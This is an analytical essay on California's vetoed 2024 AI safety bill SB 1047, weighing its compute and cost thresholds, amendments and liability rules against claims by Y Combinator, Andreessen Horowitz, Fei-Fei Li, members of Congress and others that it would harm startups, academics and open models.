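# The case that California's SB 1047 would have harmed small AI developers

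## What SB 1047 required and which developers it would have covered

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Startup founders, some academics and several California Democrats in Congress argued that it would hurt startups, university research and open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover them. Assessing these claims requires looking first at the bill's text, which changed several times during the debate.

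### From outline to veto

Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", a placeholder that states a purpose and invites comment before the real drafting. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* already contained most of the later scheme: duties that depend on the computing power behind a model, safety testing, liability for foreseeable harm, and a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers. SB 1047 followed on 7 February 2024, officially sponsored by three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

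The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. Legislators rewrote large parts of it in June and again in August. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30–9 the next day. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. He vetoed it twenty days later.

### The duties

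The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed its main duties on the "developer" of a "covered model", meaning one large and costly enough to pass a size test. These duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as any comparably grave harm. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

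SB 1047 required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The bill also required the developer to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted version.

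Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer then had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The enrolled text listed factors for judging it, including how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

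SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop training a covered model and shut down every copy or modified version they controlled. Opponents called this requirement a "kill switch". It would not have applied to copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

From 1 January 2026, the bill also required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General. The bill protected employees and contractors who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and it required the developer to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

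The Attorney General would have been the main enforcer, able to sue for injunctions, damages and civil penalties. The penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, or property damage or loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

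The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model. It would have set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster, preferably within the University of California. CalCompute was the bill's only direct offer of help to small developers, and it was limited because the consortium could not start until the legislature funded it, and its task was to write a plan.

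### The size test

The bill counted training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. A newly trained model fell under the duties only if it met both of these conditions:

1. its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, and
2. that amount of compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed them.

Salaries and data did not count towards the $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate computing costs at market prices rather than what they actually paid, even if they owned their chips or received a discount.

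The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) compares it with the European Union's threshold, which is ten times lower. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing power specified in California's threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

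The bill set a separate test for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. No covered model existed in 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model by the standards of that summer, had taken about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, too little for it to be a covered model, so nobody could have acquired duties by fine-tuning it.

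By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Government Operations Agency was to issue new FLOP thresholds for both tests, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with one seat for the open-source community. If the agency did nothing, the old thresholds would remain. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the agency could not change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. This limit matters to the argument about small developers because, even if the agency had cut the 10^26 threshold drastically, the duties would have covered only newly trained models with more than $100 million of compute behind them. Lowering the fine-tuning threshold could have extended the duties further, to anyone who spent more than $10 million on tuning a covered model.

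### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Meta got about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second from each Nvidia H100 when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $139 million. At about $1.44 an hour ($100 million ÷ 69.4 million hours), the same run would cost $100 million, putting it at both the bill's compute threshold and its cost threshold.

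| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Smallest training run under the duties |
|---|---|---|
| $3.53 | $245 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $2.74 | $190 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4×10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9×10^26 FLOP |

At prices above $1.44 per chip-hour, any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP also costs more than $100 million, so coverage depends only on the FLOP threshold. Below that price, a developer can exceed 10^26 FLOP while spending less than $100 million and stay outside the bill, so coverage depends on the dollar threshold. As the price falls further, larger models become exempt. More efficient training has the same effect, because doubling the useful work a chip does per hour halves the cost of training a given model.

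Some of the bill's supporters disliked this. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the $100 million condition, which Wiener added in June, had made the 10^26 figure irrelevant and that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter. He cited Clark's rough estimate that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips, and expected the cost to drop below $100 million within the year. (At $2 an hour, $70 million implies about 8×10^14 useful FLOP per second, double the rate in the table.) The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw the same problem and noted that fixing it might take new legislation.

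H100s are no cheaper to rent today than the $2 an hour in the example. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an even higher advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October 2026. Newer chips do more work per hour but also cost more. The Nvidia B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a chip would need to do more than six times the work per hour assumed above to bring the cost of 10^26 FLOP under $100 million. On these assumptions, the FLOP condition would still determine whether a model was covered. Cheaper compute could have exempted some large developers from the bill, but it could not have brought a cheap model under it.

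For fine-tuning, the compute threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP excluded far more developers from coverage than the $10 million cost threshold did, because that much compute costs about $42 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Five developers under the final text

Most startups in 2024 did not train large models. They used another company's model through an API, a paid connection over the internet. These startups were not developers under the bill, so it would have placed no duties on them. It could still have burdened them indirectly if their supplier passed on compliance costs or shut the model down. The supplier would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill had no similar requirement for customers. One clause would have protected startups by barring suppliers from using contract terms to shift liability under the bill onto customers.

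A startup that fine-tuned an open model for $200,000 would also have had no obligations under the bill. At the prices above, that money buys 100,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, which is half a percent of the compute floor. The spending is 2% of the dollar floor. It is unclear whether the original developer would have been responsible for the startup's model. The clause on derivatives lists fine-tuned copies only where the tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally it excludes the $200,000 copy. That was probably a drafting error, and a court might have included the copy anyway, since the bill was to be liberally construed.

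A company that spent $12 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties under the bill, because $12 million at $2 an hour buys 8.6×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the floor. Its model would have counted as a derivative for which the original developer was responsible. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gave a rule of thumb that would have included the company, $10 million or more of one's own compute, and didn't mention FLOP. The company's position was less secure than the others', though, because the agency could have lowered the FLOP floor from 2027. The Assembly committee had already cited a reason to do so, OpenAI's report that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, a tiny fraction of the original training data.

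The bill's definition of a "person" and its compute threshold both limited how far it would have applied to university laboratories. Its duties applied to a person, defined as an individual, a company or another *nongovernmental* organization, which seems to exclude public bodies such as the University of California. Stanford is private and would have counted as a person, but a laboratory with 1,000 H100s running day and night would need almost eight years to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

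A young company with a billion dollars that trained its own large model would have faced every duty, from the protocol to the yearly audit, if the training run passed 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. The bill had no exemption based on a company's age, headcount or revenue. Wiener told NPR (2024) that the bill "doesn't cover startups", which was wrong for this company. His office had been more careful in February, when *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* limited the exclusion to startups "developing less potent models". Whether a company that can spend $100 million on compute for one model is a small developer is mostly a matter of definition, but investors would call it a startup.

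### What changed, and when

Critics wrote about the bill from spring to September, and some of their complaints were accurate about one version but wrong about the next. The clearest example is the February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which had no dollar threshold and covered any model that performed similarly to one trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As methods improved, a small company might have matched that performance on a modest budget and been covered by the bill. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported this concern in June, when Wiener removed the clause.

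The early versions also had a "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most duties if it could certify, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the Assembly committee removed the exemption. The fine-tuning test still had no minimum dollar amount in July, when the law firm Orrick (2024) summarized the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The dates below are from the printed versions in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

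| Version (2024) | New models under the duties | Fine-tuning | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Any modified copy is a derivative | Certification under penalty of perjury; a new state office, the Frontier Model Division |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | A copy stops being a derivative above 25% of the original compute | Shutdown duty no longer reaches copies under open licenses |
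| 20 June | Same; agency may reset the FLOP figure from 2027 | New covered model at 3×10^25 FLOP, with no dollar floor | Limited duty exemption gone; compulsory audits from 2028 |
| 3 July | Same | Same | Perjury and the Division still in the bill |
| 19 August | Same | 3×10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; perjury and the Division gone; civil penalties only for harm or imminent threat |
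| 3 September (enrolled) | Same | Same | Audits from 2026; shutdown duty limited to models and derivatives the developer controls |

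## Y Combinator's founder letter and the claims about startups

Y Combinator, a California incubator that invests in very young companies, made the startups' case against SB 1047 to state lawmakers in an open letter in June 2024. In *Why YC went to DC*, its chief executive, Garry Tan (2024), had described lobbying in Washington earlier that year as "the voice of little tech". The letter's signatories were over 140 companies according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, roughly 140 startups according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), and more than 130 founders according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

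The letter became public within days of the 20 June amendments, and its signers welcomed the changes made so far. They objected to the perjury rule, the 10^26 threshold and the shutdown requirement. All three were in both June versions of the bill, so these objections apply whichever draft the signers had read.

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) responded on 2 August, about two weeks before the last big round of amendments, so its criticisms concern the July version of the bill.

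### Search engines and the 10^26 line

Y Combinator wrote that a court could apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or a social media feed. The argument has some basis, because SB 1047 broadly defined artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, and a search engine arguably does that. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill left "outputs", "influence" and "environments" undefined.

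But fitting this definition alone created no duties. The model also had to pass the compute and cost tests, which an ordinary search algorithm falls far below. Wiener made this point, and added that the bill never used the term "frontier model", which Y Combinator had quoted. The term did appear in the name of the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but the duties applied to "covered models". A search company could have come under the bill by training an enormous model to rank its results, but the reason would have been the model's size.

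The founders had a stronger argument when they called 10^26 FLOP an arbitrary measure of danger. Wiener said he understood the concern but defended the number as a way to exclude existing models, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) made the criticism more concrete than the founders had, saying that in five years it might be pointless to test models of this size, or a model a tenth as large might be able to cause a critical harm.

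I̶t is hard to get from there to harm to startups, though.

A badly chosen threshold either makes large companies test harmless models or exempts dangerous small ones, and the second mistake favors small developers. The committee responded by letting the regulator revise the threshold from 2027. Andreessen Horowitz then objected that this gave the regulator "far too much unchecked discretion". But the amendments set criteria for a revision, including the scientific literature and international standards, and the regulator could not change the $100 million condition.

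### Answering for other people's misuse

Y Combinator wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". SB 1047 departed from that principle by requiring developers of covered models to guard against misuse by others. The final text softened this a little by requiring that the model "materially" enable a critical harm. A developer was also not responsible if someone combined the model with other software and the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

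Wiener replied that people harmed by a model can already sue its developer, regardless of the model's size. California's general negligence rule, which the Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 would therefore not have changed the legal exposure of a six-person company selling a model that cost $2 million to train.

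Wiener went further and called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than what existing law imposed. He argued that only the Attorney General could sue, and only after a catastrophe. This was misleading because the bill's duties came on top of existing law, so private parties could still have sued a covered developer, and the Attorney General could have sued as well. The state could also have acted on an imminent threat, before any catastrophe occurred.

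Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that existing liability is weaker in practice than Wiener implied. Software companies usually have contracts with their users, and California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses where a contract governs the relationship. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* describes a liability shield that has protected American software for decades. The contract rule offers little protection against claims for death or injury, the main harms SB 1047 addressed. Still, beyond any exposure to lawsuits, the bill would have given covered developers new duties to write a safety protocol and pay for an audit.

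For everyone else, the added risk was indirect. Andreessen Horowitz warned that a court could order a large developer to shut down or delete a model, cutting off startups that had built products on it. That was possible, but the Assembly committee's analysis described these remedies as available only after harm or under an imminent threat. A startup that depends on one supplier faces a similar risk that the supplier will retire a model.

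### Perjury

Until August, the bill required a senior officer of each covered developer to sign a certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. The officer had to describe the critical harms the model might cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. Perjury in California carries a sentence of up to four years, according to *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, published by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress.

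Y Combinator told founders and legislators that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* explains that a conviction would have required a statement the person knew to be untrue. Even Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, though it described the standard as willfulness.

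Suppose a chief technology officer certifies that the company's tests found no serious risk of its model helping to make a biological weapon, and a terrorist later uses the model to help make one. The officer committed perjury if they had seen results showing that the model gave working instructions, but not if they believed the certificate, however bad the tests were. The rule is closer to prosecuting a Ford executive for lying to the state about the results of a brake test than to Chamber of Progress's comparison, which was prosecuting Ford because someone used a Mustang in a bank robbery.

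Several critics made a better argument against the perjury rule, which was that an officer had to swear to things nobody knew how to measure. The July text required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, and explained only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, had already called the required certainty impracticable. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* points out that leading researchers disagree about how to protect models against the risks the bill described, and predicts that some developers would pay for expensive legal advice while others would not release their best models. Andreessen Horowitz expected lawyers to tell officers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less useful to the state.

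I find no answer to this in Wiener's letter.

 

An honest guess is not perjury, so the realistic risks were legal bills and delay rather than prison, and only companies training covered models faced them.

In June, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published a coalition letter that overstated the point. It said the "limited duty exemption" would force developers to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. But the exemption was optional, and reasonable assurance was less than a guarantee. The Assembly committee removed the exemption that same month.

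Wiener dropped the perjury rule in August, six weeks after defending it. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that only civil penalties remained for false statements to the authorities. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", giving lawyers a more familiar standard. The officer no longer faced the threat of prison, but still had to sign a statement containing much the same assessments of risks that were difficult to measure.

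### Leaving California

Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would escape the bill, which would create "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so moving to Austin would not help a company avoid it.

Neither description fits the bill's text very well. The enrolled bill did not exempt companies from other states, but it did not expressly tie its duties to doing business in California either. It defined a developer simply as a person who trains a covered model. Andreessen Horowitz noticed this gap and argued that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. A court would probably have had to settle the question. A Texas company selling its model to Californians would have struggled to argue that California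 could not regulate the sale, but it is less clear whether California could have imposed duties that applied before training to work done entirely in Texas.

There was little evidence that companies would leave. Andreessen Horowitz noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, but these figures covered the whole industry and predated the bill. By contrast, Bay Area companies raised more than $27 billion in 2023, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

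Andreessen Horowitz gave a more useful example from Europe, where Apple and Meta had announced that they would hold back some AI products because of EU regulations. If large developers had done the same in California, local startups could have lost access to models even if no company left the state. A startup below the bill's thresholds would have had no duties to avoid by relocating.

### The moving threshold

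Andreessen Horowitz disputed that startups were below the thresholds. It wrote that even early-stage AI companies "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, and cited the large sums investors had given them. But the bill counted only the compute used to train a single model, so a company that raised $150 million and spent it on salaries, data, offices and several models could stay well below the threshold.

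The firm's evidence on model sizes has a similar problem, because it applies the threshold for *fine-tuning* a covered model, 3×10^25 FLOP, to models' original training. The firm counted at least three existing models above that threshold (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4) and suggested that the number of covered models would soon triple. None of the three was a covered model, and none came from a small company.

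Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill's definition of a developer contradicts this, because the duties stayed with the original developer when fine-tuning fell below the threshold. That developer might then have restricted what its customers could do, but this would have burdened them indirectly rather than making them subject to the law.

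To support the prediction about growth, the firm cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a company that trained a model with 10^24 FLOP in 2024 would reach 10^26 in a little over three years. Andreessen Horowitz compared the threshold to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted computers by speed and would now cover a smartphone. The $100 million condition guarded against this for new models, but the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

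The table shows the difference if the price of compute halves every two years, in line with the firm's appeal to Moore's law, while the thresholds stay the same. It starts from the 2024 costs at $2 per chip-hour, and each row describes a run just over the FLOP threshold.

| Year | New model: cost of 10^26 FLOP | Covered? | Fine-tuning: cost of 3×10^25 FLOP | Covered under July text? | Covered under August text? |
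|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $139 million | Yes | $42 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | $69 million | No | $21 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2030 | $17 million | No | $5.2 million | Yes | No |
| 2034 | $4.3 million | No | $1.3 million | Yes | No |

Under the July text, a startup that spent $1.3 million on fine-tuning a covered model could eventually have become subject to all the bill's duties. The regulator could have made this happen sooner by lowering the FLOP threshold. Chip rents have not fallen nearly as fast as this assumes since 2024, but the text did leave this gap, and Wiener overlooked it when he said the bill covered "only" models costing over $100 million to train. The $10 million minimum added in August closed the gap.

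Andreessen Horowitz also argued that developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered. This was not a serious difficulty for most startups, because a company decides in advance roughly how many chips to use and for how long, and the bill let it use its own reasonable estimate of the market price of computing at the start of training. A company with training costs near $100 million had more reason to worry, since the definition did not specify whether abandoned runs counted towards the total.

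### Who counts as a startup

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "startup". Wiener wrote that the duties fell on "only large labs, not startups", as if a company could not be both. Andreessen Horowitz used the word for almost any young AI company, however rich. To show that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, it cited an article about OpenAI, which was reportedly on course to lose as much as $5 billion that year. A company in that position can afford a safety protocol. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* raises the related question of whether Y Combinator's preferred term, "little tech", still fits a startup backed by the largest venture firms.

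The definition matters for the companies in between, which have enough money to train one very large model but lack Google's revenue and legal staff. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb its costs more easily. Wiener replied that Google and Meta would hardly oppose a bill that favored them. That reasonably answers the charge that they had designed the bill for their own benefit, but a rule that Google opposes can still burden its smaller rivals more.

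How much SB 1047 would have burdened a smaller developer depends on what compliance would have cost, and neither letter gave a figure. At $5 million a year, compliance would have added a noticeable 5% to the spending of a company that had just spent $100 million on compute, but the same amount would have been negligible for Google. This difference does not support Midha's claim that smaller companies and academics would be "completely left out in the cold", because nearly all of them would have paid nothing. By late August, Fortune (2024) described the thresholds as exempting "most smaller startups", which is more accurate than what either Wiener or Andreessen Horowitz had been telling founders.

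## The objections of Fei-Fei Li, other academics and members of Congress

A startup or university group far below the thresholds could still have suffered from SB 1047 if the bill had changed what larger companies did. Many small developers work with open models that Meta and other large companies train at great expense and then give away. Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, described the danger in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. Her argument has three steps:

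1. The bill makes a large developer liable when somebody misuses a model it has released.
2. The developer responds by no longer releasing open models.
3. Small companies, which cannot afford to train such models themselves, lose access to them.

### From liability to lost access

SB 1047 would have made developers of covered models responsible for some of what other people did with them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep a model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm. When testing the model, they would also have had to consider what someone could do by modifying it, for example by removing its safeguards. A company that sells access to a closed model can filter requests and ban customers, but a company that publishes weights can do neither once people have downloaded them. The company publishing weights would have had to assess how dangerous the model was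 without its safeguards, and it could not have published them if the risk was unreasonable.

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that a developer could run the proper safety tests and still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. The bill was less harsh than he described, because it required reasonable care, and proper tests would have been good evidence of that. It also excluded harms that the developer's release did not cause or materially enable. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would probably ask whether the attacker could have succeeded without the developer.

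Suppose someone modifies an open model and uses it to plan an attack on a power grid. If an equally capable model was already free to download, the developer would have had a good defense. If the developer had published the weights after its own tests showed that the model could plan such an attack, it would have faced liability under the bill, and probably under ordinary negligence law too.

Even a good legal defense costs money, and a company that gives a model away earns little from it directly. A modest legal risk could plausibly have persuaded some large developers to keep their weights private.

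This would have affected only their largest models. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, accepted that it would not ban any existing open model but predicted a gradual phasing out of open models "near today's frontier". Meta could have kept giving away models with up to 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B without any duties under the bill. Small developers would have kept the open models they had in 2024 and gained somewhat better ones, but the gap between those and the best closed models might have widened.

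Lofgren weakened the last step of her own argument in a second letter, which she wrote with Anna Eshoo, a fellow Democrat from Silicon Valley. To argue that the bill would not stop terrorists, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) pointed out that developers in other states could still release open models and that Californians could download them. But a startup in Oakland could download the same models. If every large American developer had stopped releasing them, the startup would have lost access, and so would malicious users.

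### Li's four objections

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the university's institute for human-centered AI. In a *Fortune* article of 6 August 2024, she objected to the bill's liability for original developers, its "kill switch", its effect on university research and its size threshold.

On liability, Li argued that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every use of their models. Budding coders had no duties under the bill. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied in an open letter that even large developers did not have to predict every use. The bill required them to take reasonable precautions against mass casualties and a few other extreme harms. Li's claim that developers would "act defensively" was stronger, because the bill was meant to make the largest ones more careful, and withholding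 a model's weights is one way to be careful.

Li's claim about the kill switch was wrong. She feared that programmers would hesitate to build on open models because someone might delete "the programs they download". The shutdown requirement in the California Legislature's final text covered only copies "controlled by a developer", not those on a startup's own machines. The June amendments had already excluded copies under open licenses, so this limit was not a late concession to Li.

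Lofgren made the same mistake a day later, when she wrote that no entrepreneur would build on a system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time". Developers of closed models can do this to startups that use their APIs, and plenty of entrepreneurs built on those models. Startups that want to avoid the problem usually use an open model. The bill separately required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer, but only a customer using enough compute to train a covered model.

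The misunderstanding persisted after several corrections. In September, Mark Lemley, who teaches technology law at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open code could not track every change and make sure an "off switch" still worked. The bill did not require them to do so. Lemley also thought compliance would remain a significant burden for these companies despite the amendments, which is a fair description of the testing duties, at least for a company releasing a covered model.

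Li's point about university research is stronger. She asked how universities would train students without access to open models. The bill did not prevent professors from studying such models, so the harm depended on large developers withholding their weights. That loss could have been serious, because researchers who study how a model works internally need the weights, and an API usually provides only the model's answers. Some of this work is safety research, as R Street noted in its letter. Marcus replied to Li that companies able to spend $100 million on a training run were not "little tech". This answers the claim that the bill would have burdened small developers directly, but Li was concerned about students using models that someone else had paid for.

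Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold in 2024, but worried that they might cross it if governments invested far more in university computing. She described the test as either a certain amount of computing power or a cost of $100 million, but a new model had to exceed both. At the rate in the earlier cost example, a university would need about 32,000 H100s for three months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A private university such as Stanford would then have had to comply, and Li was right that the bill had no exception for research. But it is hard to see why Stanford should be allowed to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon when Google could not.

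### Bengio's reply

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, were the bill's most prominent academic supporters. On 7 August they wrote to California's leaders with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that developers would not need a license.

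A week later, Bengio answered Li in the *Fortune* article *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He pointed out that the drafters had limited the shutdown requirement so that open developers could comply. But he wrote that complying would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

This answer is more useful than Wiener's assurances because it is frank about the drawback. Bengio thought the drawback was acceptable because nobody can recall an open model after its release. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images, against its developer's terms. The example illustrates the recall problem well, but SB 1047 would not have helped because this abuse fell outside the bill's definition of critical harm.

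### The veto letter and Ng's electric motor

The academic opposition also appealed to Newsom directly. By 16 September, *Open Letter*, a short request for a veto, listed 228 signatories, at least four of them twice. Three Berkeley professors headed the list, and Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University without mentioning that he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Most signatories were founders, engineers and investors, and only about 20 gave a university affiliation.

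The letter had little room for argument, but some signatories added comments. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley said that the bill would kill the open development that AI research, including safety research, depends on. The chief executive of Tulip Trials, a healthcare startup, said that the company could not do its work without open models. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, connected the bill to the loss of such models by predicting that large organizations would find it "far too risky" to publish weights. William Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, expected the bill to divert money from teaching, which is harder to connect with anything in the bill's text.

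Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI through the company DeepLearning.AI, objected to regulating AI models at all. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he argued that regulators should control applications of AI instead. He compared models to electric motors, which can go into blenders, dialysis machines or guided bombs. If motor manufacturers were held responsible for every harmful use, he wrote, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He credited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the principle that safety is a property of applications, not models.

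Ng was writing about an early summer version of the bill, but his principle applies to every version. It works well for a product like a medical chatbot, which a regulator can inspect while holding the company that sells it responsible, but less well for the harms in SB 1047. A terrorist who uses a downloaded model to design a weapon has no product for a regulator to inspect, and designing the weapon is already a crime. To intervene earlier, the state would have to act on the model or on the physical materials.

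Lofgren and Eshoo instead suggested federal controls on the materials and tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such controls would have spared open developers entirely, but they would do little against cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

Ng also observed that no known defense could stop people from using fine-tuning to remove an open model's safety training, and he gave this as a reason compliance was impossible. It is also the best reason to test a powerful model before release, since nobody can fix the problem afterwards. If tests showed that a model was harmless without its safeguards, the developer could have published it, so the bill would have stopped an open release only where the danger was real or the developer could not tell whether it was.

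### The letters from Congress

Lofgren's letter of 7 August also raised objections beyond open models. She thought that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill, that the bill neglected misinformation and discrimination, and that it would make companies follow guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He listed nine other California bills on subjects such as deepfakes and automated decisions, and noted that the federal standards institute, NIST, had published detailed draft guidance in July. The bill only required developers to "consider" such guidance.

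Wiener also corrected Lofgren on the shutdown requirement and repeated that the bill did not apply to startups or smaller companies. He did not answer her point that large companies might stop giving their models away. Lofgren had cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open models for now instead of restricting them. The report was evidence against acting in 2024, but it offered little evidence about models larger than any that existed at the time.

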